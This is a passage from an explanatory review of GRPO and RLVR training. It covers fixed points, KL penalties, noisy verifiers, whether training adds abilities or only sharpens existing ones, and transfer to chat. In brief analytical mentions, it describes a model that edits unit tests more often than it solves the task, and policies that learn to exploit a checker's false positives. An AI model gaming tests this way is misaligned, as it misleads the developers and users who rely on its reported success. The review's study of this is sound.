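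There may be more than one fixed point. The first problem has three, at success rates of about 68 percent, 93.5 percent and almost exactly 100 percent. The middle one is unstable, so a policy at 95 percent would rise to almost 100 over the next rounds, while one at 90 percent would fall back to 68. Training that starts from the reference policy leads to 68 percent, but a large enough random fluctuation in a noisy run could move it past 93.5 percent and lead it to settle near 100 instead.

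The derivation assumes that the optimiser finds the exact best policy in each round and that the network can represent any policy. It also uses true probabilities, which a real run can only estimate from a handful of attempts. Mroueh relaxes the first two assumptions slightly, proving that if the errors from all the rounds add up to a small total, the final pass rate differs from the fixed point by at most twice that total. But nobody knows in advance how large the errors in a given run will be.

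The formula also leaves out clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Mroueh calls this the main limitation, but later research suggests it matters less than the other limitations. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues calculate that clipping has almost no effect on the direction of training when the steps are small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that a policy at a fixed point has stopped changing, so there is nothing to clip. That paper covers rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different, and in its simulations clipped training ended close to the predicted fixed points.

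### The test on grade-school maths

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K with β = 0.1 and 16 attempts per question. After one pass through the training questions, the model's average success rate over 50 attempts at each of 1,319 test questions had risen from 21 to 37.5 percent.

Mroueh also tracked the success rates on a few individual test questions. Some quickly reached 100 percent, others swung up and down, and those that started at 0 hardly moved. The average distance between the success rates and their predicted fixed points shrank during training and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

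The remaining gap must have been large. At β = 0.1 the exponent in the formula is never much below 20, so each round multiplies the starting odds by at least about 485 million. Even a question the model solves once in a million attempts would have a fixed point above 99 percent. The formula therefore predicts near-perfect scores on almost every question with p<sub>ref</sub> above 0. An average of 37.5 percent could fit that only if the model had no chance at all on most of the questions. The swings don't fit either, because at this β the formula predicts that the pass rate jumps almost to 1 in a single round and stays there.

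The test's setup also matched the theory only loosely. The recursion describes success on one problem over many rounds, but this run used each training question once and measured success on different questions. The formula applies to each problem separately, so it can't predict how training on one will affect another. The rise in accuracy fits Mroueh's claim that GRPO improves on the starting model, but it is weak evidence for the formula itself because most successful training would produce a rise.

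Finite groups explain part of the shortfall. Sixteen attempts at a one-in-a-million question will almost certainly all fail, and GRPO then learns nothing from it, whatever the formula predicts. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K in groups of four and found that every attempt had the same result in 69 percent of the groups. They also prove that calculating from the average success rate underestimates how often this happens. If a model solves half of its problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, its average of 50 percent suggests that all four attempts will have the same result in one group in eight, but this will actually happen in about two groups in three.

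Nie and colleagues then replaced GRPO's advantage with a fixed +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so that groups whose answers all passed or all failed still produced an update. Accuracy on the GSM8K test set was 73.8 percent, against 28.4 percent for the standard group-average method. Both methods used the same pass-or-fail reward, so how an algorithm turns results into updates can matter far more in practice than the theoretical endpoint.

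### Other ways to calculate the endpoint

A month before Mroueh, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, had asked which policies GRPO would leave unchanged. They used the KL estimate from GRPO's original description, and found that near a fixed point it acts like a different penalty, the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. For pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, their condition reduces to

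$$p-\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\beta}=p_{\text{ref}}$$

With this penalty, the pass rate for the first problem in the table settles at 67 percent, close to the 68 percent at Mroueh's fixed point. For the second problem it settles at 4 percent, while Mroueh's fixed point is below 1 percent.

Vojnovic and Yun also show that the pass rate at the fixed point is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any non-zero p<sub>ref</sub>. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library at the time, this minimum is 99.8 percent, so the reference policy has almost no influence on the pass rate at the fixed point. Their analysis describes policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, but does not prove that training reaches them.

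In Vojnovic and Yun's formula, the fixed point also depends on group size. With only two attempts per group and β = 1, it is √p<sub>ref</sub>, or 45 percent for the first problem instead of 67. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *Predictable GRPO*, that group size changes only how much the pass rate fluctuates, not where it settles. Their result is an approximation that held roughly for the two group sizes they tried, but it seems unlikely to hold for very small groups.

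Ghosh and colleagues take Mroueh's fixed point as given and model how training approaches it. In their equations the pass rate behaves like a weight on a spring. The pull towards the fixed point is the spring, and the optimiser's momentum, its tendency to keep moving in the direction of earlier updates, gives the weight its inertia. Training becomes unstable when

$$K\,\eta\,K_{\text{refresh}}>1-\mu$$

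where K is the strength of the pull, η the learning rate, μ the momentum, and K<sub>refresh</sub> the number of updates between fresh batches of attempts. With a momentum of 0.9, the right side is only 0.1. A developer who reuses old attempts for too long is correcting for where the policy used to be, so the corrections overshoot.

The resulting curve accounted for at least 91 percent of the variation in training reward across three language models. This fit is limited evidence for the formula, since many others can also describe a curve that starts slowly, rises and flattens. None of those runs was near the instability threshold, which Ghosh and colleagues confirmed only in a small simulation.

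General proofs that GRPO converges require assumptions about the shape of the optimization problem. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that one standard assumption, a single peak with no flat directions, probably fails for language models. A weaker assumption allows many equally good peaks but requires a strong training signal wherever performance is far from the best. This seems unlikely to hold for a problem the model almost never solves, because performance is near its worst but the signal is close to zero.

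### Training without a KL penalty

Many current runs set β to 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, does so "following standard practice". Mroueh's formula divides by β, so it doesn't apply to these runs. As β shrinks towards 0, though, the pass rate it predicts approaches 100 percent for every problem with p<sub>ref</sub> above 0.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, confirm that endpoint with a different argument. They show that GRPO without the penalty approximately performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p, averaged over the training problems, where p is the model's probability of giving an answer marked correct. Older algorithms use p itself or its logarithm. All of these functions increase with p, so a flexible enough model maximises any of them by giving only answers marked correct.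 The choice of function affects which problems improve first, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer GRPO's.

Infinitely many policies reach this maximum, as Dymetman points out, so it doesn't determine what the model will write. One policy might always give the same correct answer, and another might spread its probability over a thousand correct answers, but both pass every time and score 1. With a KL penalty there is a single best policy, which multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same amount and so preserves their relative frequencies. When β is exactly 0, nothing in the objective favours variety.

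Rad and colleagues work out which policy GRPO reaches in that case. They group a model's responses by the method used to solve a problem and treat training as natural selection among those methods. If 60 percent of the correct responses use one method and 40 percent use another, the first gradually and completely replaces the second, even though both earn the same reward.

A small penalty may not prevent this. The best policy under the penalty preserves variety only if the network can represent that variety, and Dymetman built a small example where a network can't. The model generates sequences of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the one before it, and passes if the first and last symbols match. Nine sequences pass. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one. The model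 could represent other policies that were much closer to the ideal mix, but they passed less often. Language models are far more flexible than this one, so the example shows only that the collapse is possible.

Real runs without a KL penalty can also stall long before reaching 100 percent accuracy. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compared training a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries with no KL penalty and with one that started at β = 0.005 and fell to 0 by step 80. Without the penalty, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving. With it, the model was still learning after step 100 and ended about 2 percent more accurate. Both runs finished with β at 0, so they had the same theoretical optimum.

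### Does a noisy check lower the endpoint?

Two analyses of unreliable verifiers seem to disagree. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, add random errors to Mroueh's recursion. With section 4's error rates, a for false positives and b for false negatives, the exponent becomes

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)+\varepsilon}}$$

where q is again the measured pass rate. As long as a + b is below 1, they prove, the model still improves on the reference policy but settles at a strictly lower success rate than with a perfect check. For the first problem in the table, error rates of 10 percent each way lower the fixed point from 68 to about 55 percent. More training won't recover the difference.

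Rad and colleagues conclude that accuracy heads towards 100 percent if 1 − a − b is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Noise that doesn't change the sign affects only the speed of training. They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, and performance switched from improving to deteriorating at the predicted point.

The KL penalty explains the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues include it, so the policy settles where the reward's pull balances the pull towards the reference policy, and noise weakens only the reward's pull. The main result from Rad and colleagues omits the penalty, so nothing opposes the reward, and even a weak reward eventually brings the policy to the same endpoint as a strong one.

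Experiments suggest that moderate random noise lowers scores only slightly over a run of ordinary length. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best unit-test score reached at each combination of error rates. The score was 0.892 when both rates were 5 percent, 0.869 when both were 30 percent, and 0.781 when both were 50 percent. At 50 percent the verifier's verdicts were random, so most of each score did not depend on its ability to judge correctness. Measured from that 0.781 baseline, the run with 30 percent errors kept about four-fifths of the gain seen with 5 percent errors. Almost all of these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be chance.

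All of this assumes constant error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, supports section 4's distinction between random errors, which mostly delay learning, and exploitable false positives, which lead to plateaus or collapse. In the formulas, a policy that learns to exploit the check raises *a* as it trains, which moves the endpoint.

### Reward models lead to an optimum too

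The KL-penalised objective has a single best policy for any score with an upper limit, including one from a reward model. If the developer freezes the reward model, the best policy for RLHF is the reference policy reweighted by e<sup>r/β</sup>, the same rule that gives the 98–2 split in section 3.

This optimum is simpler than Mroueh's fixed point. The scores don't depend on how well the current policy is doing, so the optimum is fixed from the start and needs no recursion. Training therefore has a definite endpoint with human preferences as well as with verifiable rewards.

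With either kind of reward, the optimum moves if the developer changes the objective during training, whether by introducing a new reward model or by replacing the reference policy with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. If training under a fixed score reaches its optimum and the developer then resets the reference, the next optimum multiplies the original probabilities by e<sup>r/β</sup> a second time, which has the same effect as halving β.

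*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used this equivalence to compare two RLHF schedules with the same optimum at every stage. One reset the reference policy, and the other kept it and lowered β. Lowering β worked better than leaving it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still. The two schedules would have given identical results if both had reached the optimum, so at least one did not reach it.

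The theory describes what happens to the score, whichever reward a developer uses. In Mroueh's formula, p is the chance of passing the check, which equals the chance of being right only if the check makes no mistakes. In section 4's hard coding problem, the starting model edited the tests ten times as often as it solved the task. With a KL penalty, that ratio is unchanged at the fixed point. Without one, the selection process that Rad and colleagues describe favours the most common way of passing at the start, so the model would stop solving the problem altogether as its pass rate approached 100 percent.

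## Does pass-or-fail training add abilities or sharpen those a model already has?

Training can raise a model's pass rate by teaching it to solve new problems or by making it more consistent at problems it sometimes solves already. Researchers call the second effect sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce. Mroueh's theorem that a success rate of zero stays at zero does not prove that pass-or-fail training can only sharpen, because it leaves out how practice on one problem can help with another.

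### Solving a problem in k attempts

To tell the two effects apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

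$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easier one 20 percent of the time and the harder one 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to 0.1 percent.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.1% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 53.1% |
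| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The trained model is four times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but with 11 or more attempts the starting model does better.

Arguments about these numbers often mix up three claims: that a correct answer was reachable by sampling, that a user could have got it in practice, and that training taught the model a new method. A high pass@256 supports only the first. The starting model would get two or three of 256 answers to the harder problem right, and a user without a test suite or proof checker couldn't tell which. Pass@1 is a better measure of what a user could get in practice. Neither number shows whether training taught a new method, because a model can also improve by using a familiar method more often or with fewer mistakes.

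### Why training can lose problems

GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers a model produces. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92 percent of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems updates the same network and can make the correct answer to the hard problem even less likely.

Some rare successes aren't worth reinforcing. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a hard geometry problem for which the model wrote only the final answer, 40, and earned the full reward because it was correct. When the researchers trained a model on one problem at a time, easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems, but hard ones sometimes made it less accurate than it was before training.

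### The case for sharpening

The dispute took shape in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR-trained models with their starting models, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For maths, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

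The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark of undergraduate science and maths, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

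| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Three of the six algorithms compared, including PPO, finished with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Results on individual problems also pointed to sharpening. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

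To check whether training had given the model new methods, Yue and colleagues measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model. The answers resembled ones the starting model was already likely to write. This is the study's most direct evidence about methods, but it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the original at every number of attempts. This method is called distillation. Yue and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might add new abilities. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger training runs at leading developers.

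### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to whether an answer is right (see section 4). In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
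| Answers matching an incorrect label | 24.1 points |
| Random choice | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not show the same effect, according to a co-author's account in Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, because correct and incorrect answers score the same on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, without running it, and does better at maths when it does so. Training made this habit more common even when the rewards were random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) links the bias to GRPO's clipping of large updates. Under random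 rewards, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but that alone doesn't improve its accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in the field to this kind of data contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that meaningless rewards can help even without contamination.

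The gains may be inflated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat careful prompting, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's commentary on the paper, estimates that a fairer starting score would cut each gain by about 15 points, leaving about 15 points for correct rewards and 5 for random ones.

A later experiment supports the estimate for correct rewards. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in any of the boxes that models put around final answers. Under this lenient rule, the same starting model scored 64.5 percent on MATH-500, and GRPO raised that by 13 points. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore comes from changes in how the model presents its answers.

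A large gain by Qwen2.5-Math on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless it clearly exceeds the gain from training with random rewards. This caution applies less strongly to Llama and OLMo.

### Were the starting model's answers lucky guesses?

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and this becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time.

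Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, using up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each chain several times.

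The starting model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more persuasive because those problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model soon found valid solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the DAPO training data contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

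Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on the training problems, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. In their own training run, the effect was still incomplete after 180 steps. The model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers came from flawed reasoning.

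CoT-Pass@K is a better measure of whether a model could reach a valid solution, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. Checking each chain of reasoning several times reduces random mistakes but can't correct a consistent bias against the starting model's writing style. When Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest AIME 2024 problems by hand, they found that a smaller starting model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six they could assess.

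Lucky guesses also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by chance. Those results are mixed. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones, while Wen and colleagues cite another project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of coding problems.

### Counting gains and losses separately

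A model could learn to solve new problems and still have a lower pass@256 if it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues investigated this in June 2026 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each and no KL penalty.

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the fall starts with how quickly pass@256 reaches its ceiling. Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 1 percent lifts its pass@256 from 0 to 92 percent, while going from 12.5 to 100 percent adds almost nothing. So once one of the eight attempts succeeds, more training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can barely improve pass@256. It can still narrow the range of answers the model gives, which may make the model lose solutions to other problems. They call this overtraining.

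Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

The researchers then tracked each of 976 test problems. Before training, the model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

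Some of these changes are chance. A model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 300 could easily fail 256 times and then succeed once in the next 256. If a problem goes from no successes to c successes, the probability that all c would fall in the later batch by chance is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50 percent for one success and about 3 percent for five. Only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been about equally common. So the losses are well established, but many of the gains at the end of training could be luck. There were more gains early on, 70 after the second pass, but again only three had at least five successes.

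In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO would have ignored these problems, but this method gave every failed attempt a negative score. Pass@256 then rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Because every sampled answer was wrong, the updates only made those answers less likely, which left more probability for others. The result is therefore better evidence that the model searched more widely than that it learned a new method.

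A milder version of this approach reduced or dropped updates on problems the model already often solved. It kept pass@256 within half a point of the starting model's on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems. Pass@1 still improved on all four, though by slightly less than with GRPO. Each result comes from one run of one 7-billion-parameter model, but together they suggest developers can avoid much of the loss of diversity.

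### Better steps make longer chains possible

A model can become able to solve a long problem without learning any new kind of step. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the problem about once in 400 attempts. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in six attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented systems of algebra, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and the task is to combine moves forwards and backwards along a number line. "FWD(ad)" means 3 steps forwards and "BACK(ef)" means 33 steps back. Together they give "BACK(ec)", or 30 steps back. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on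 problems with two to five operations.

Before training, the models failed all 128 attempts at some of these longer problems. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on the ones they solved. A few lucky answers could not explain such a large change. A 60 percent success rate on a five-step problem would require about 90 percent accuracy on each step. The product of the success rates on individual steps also closely tracked success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

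Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability, but whether it counts as new depends partly on the number of attempts allowed. A model with a 0.24 percent success rate would probably fail all 128 attempts at a problem, yet it would have a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. By the 1,024-attempt test, the model could already solve the problem before training. In practice, the difference between one success in 400 attempts and one in six matters a great deal, especially when nobody can check the answers. The experiment is good evidence that training on short tasks can help models solve longer ones often enough to be useful, but the models did so by combining operations they had practised.

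Llama and Gemma improved but got worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen mostly kept its existing skills.

### Adding solutions from a stronger model

A developer can show a model how to solve problems it never solves on its own. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined this with RLVR in three rounds. In each round, they sorted the training problems by how many attempts the model needed, up to 256. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, all to problems at or just beyond the model's limit, before applying GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

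Across five models and three maths benchmarks, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved. Chance alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so most of this improvement is probably real.

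The exact size of the gain is less certain. Cai and colleagues give two different sets of scores for two of the models, and the lower set would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points. Some starting scores also look too low. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition maths solved only 15.2 percent of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt in this study. If it often ran out of space or gave its answer in the wrong format, some of the gain may come from fixing those problems.

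The teacher's solutions make it hard to say what reinforcement learning contributed. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend what a model solves, and even a few dozen examples might teach it a useful method. Cai and colleagues compared their full procedure with the starting models and ordinary RLVR, but not with training on the teacher's solutions alone. Their results show that the combination can extend what a model solves, but not that pass-or-fail rewards would have done so without the teacher.

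## How well do gains carry over between checkable and open-ended tasks?

If training on maths and code also made models better at giving advice, developers would have less need for a reward that measures good advice. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked how much improvement in automatically graded areas would carry over to other tasks. Toner also asked which other hard problems developers could grade automatically, and argued that AI would keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of these questions had a favourable answer.

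There was reason to expect some gains to carry over, because reasoning models had learned from maths and code to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and break problems into smaller pieces, which ought to help with almost any task. Results from commercial products were harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, did well outside maths and code, but OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, so nobody outside the company could tell how much each kind of training had contributed.

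Toner guessed that developers would find automatic checks for only a small share of the tasks they cared about, but that gains on those tasks would carry over enough to let them cover many more with small, hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area. Toner was unsure whether one dataset could cover an area as broad as managing an online business or only one as narrow as booking a flight.

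### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A typical RLVR model and a typical RLHF model differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing them can't show how well gains carry over from one kind of task to the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the rewards one at a time. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 prompts, the same PPO settings and no KL penalty.

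The prompts came from three pools: competition maths, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A program checked the maths answers against a key, and a small language model did the same for the web questions. In other runs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored the whole response without seeing a key.

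In the table, AIME is the average score over three years of the competition, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are open-ended tests in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The score is roughly the share of comparisons won, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects it for answer length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
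|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
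| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths and programming scores rose by similar amounts in every run. Training on chat produced a MATH-500 score almost as high as training on maths did, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The open-ended scores varied much more. On AlpacaEval 2, chat training reached 61.2 percent, about twice the score of maths training with a verifier. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 percent, so more checkable data didn't close the gap.

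The choice of reward mattered more when the prompts allowed more varied answers. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when training on maths prompts and 12.7 when training on web questions. Two correct solutions to a competition problem may differ little in ways a reader would care about, so there is less to learn from the reward model's scores. The study did not test a verifier on chat prompts, because those prompts had no answer key.

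Yin and colleagues also tried the two kinds of training in sequence, with twice as much training as the runs in the table. Training on maths with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order gave 80.4 and 52.2. Both orders scored well below chat training alone on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly above it on Arena-Hard, at just over 80. The results are therefore mixed on whether the extra maths harmed open-ended performance. It is clearer that putting the verifier first helped with maths.

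### How much of the improvement is transfer?

Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained as an assistant, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit. After maths training, only 3 percent did. A model that learns from maths problems to answer the question and then stop will win more comparisons, even if its advice is no better. That would explain why maths training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 27.2 in the first five passes through the data, then added less than 3 points in the next ten. Chat training added almost 19 points between its fifth and fifteenth passes.

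A smaller experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Training on maths with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 chat score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1. Neither kind of training improved the model's maths much. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with maths training and to 47.2 with chat training.

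Correctness may still have mattered, despite the match on MATH-500. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning, and a model from the same series could usually pick out the correct maths answer in section 3's benchmark. An even weaker signal might have been enough, since some Qwen models improve at maths with random rewards (section 6), and Yin and colleagues didn't test random rewards for comparison. They did rule out tidier formatting as the cause of the gains, because correct answers in the wrong format were rare throughout, while answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 percent to about 20 percent with either kind of training.

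The verifier-trained run's lead on the hardest maths is uncertain. It scored 14.3 on AIME, 2.6 points above the chat run, but two runs of the half-maths, half-chat mixture that differed only in their random seed scored 14.4 and 12.9. When Yin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, chat training scored higher on AIME, by 15.7 to 13.5. Chat training also kept its lead in open-ended quality at the larger size, scoring 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 against 35.6 for maths training.

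The size of that gap depends on which model judges the answers. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then repeated the judging for three of the models with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order stayed the same, but the chat model's lead over the maths model shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Longer answers explain only part of the lead, because the chat model still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after discounting for length and formatting. No people rated the answers, so a preference that the reward model shares with both judges would look like better quality.

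The study also covers only single replies, without the long reasoning that Toner expected to be useful elsewhere.

### Reasoning before answering open-ended questions

Long reasoning can help with chat, but learning it on maths alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained to reason about maths did worse than ordinary assistants on WildBench, a test built from real user requests. They then trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, and used a reward model to score only the reply. This combines the long reasoning of RLVR with the reward from RLHF.

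Bhaskar and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one that reasoned and one that didn't, using the same reward model and the same prompts, about 7,500 requests from real conversations. On average across three chat tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 39.2 with reasoning and 31.8 without.

Before reinforcement learning, both models in each pair had been trained on answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reasoning models had also seen examples of simulated reasoning. Those examples alone don't explain the result, because the Llama model that reasoned led by only 0.9 points at that stage, and reinforcement learning widened the lead to 8.2 points.

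The new models also beat several maths-trained reasoning models by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative writing. Language models judged these chat tests too, so a shared bias towards certain answers could again explain part of the lead. On a general-knowledge test, the new models usually did slightly worse, scoring lower than their non-reasoning counterparts in three of four pairs, with a difference of 5.5 points in one pair.

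These results suggest that the long reasoning in RLVR is useful beyond maths, but that a model needs training on open-ended requests, with some reward for good replies, before it uses that reasoning well on them.

### What maths training does to other skills

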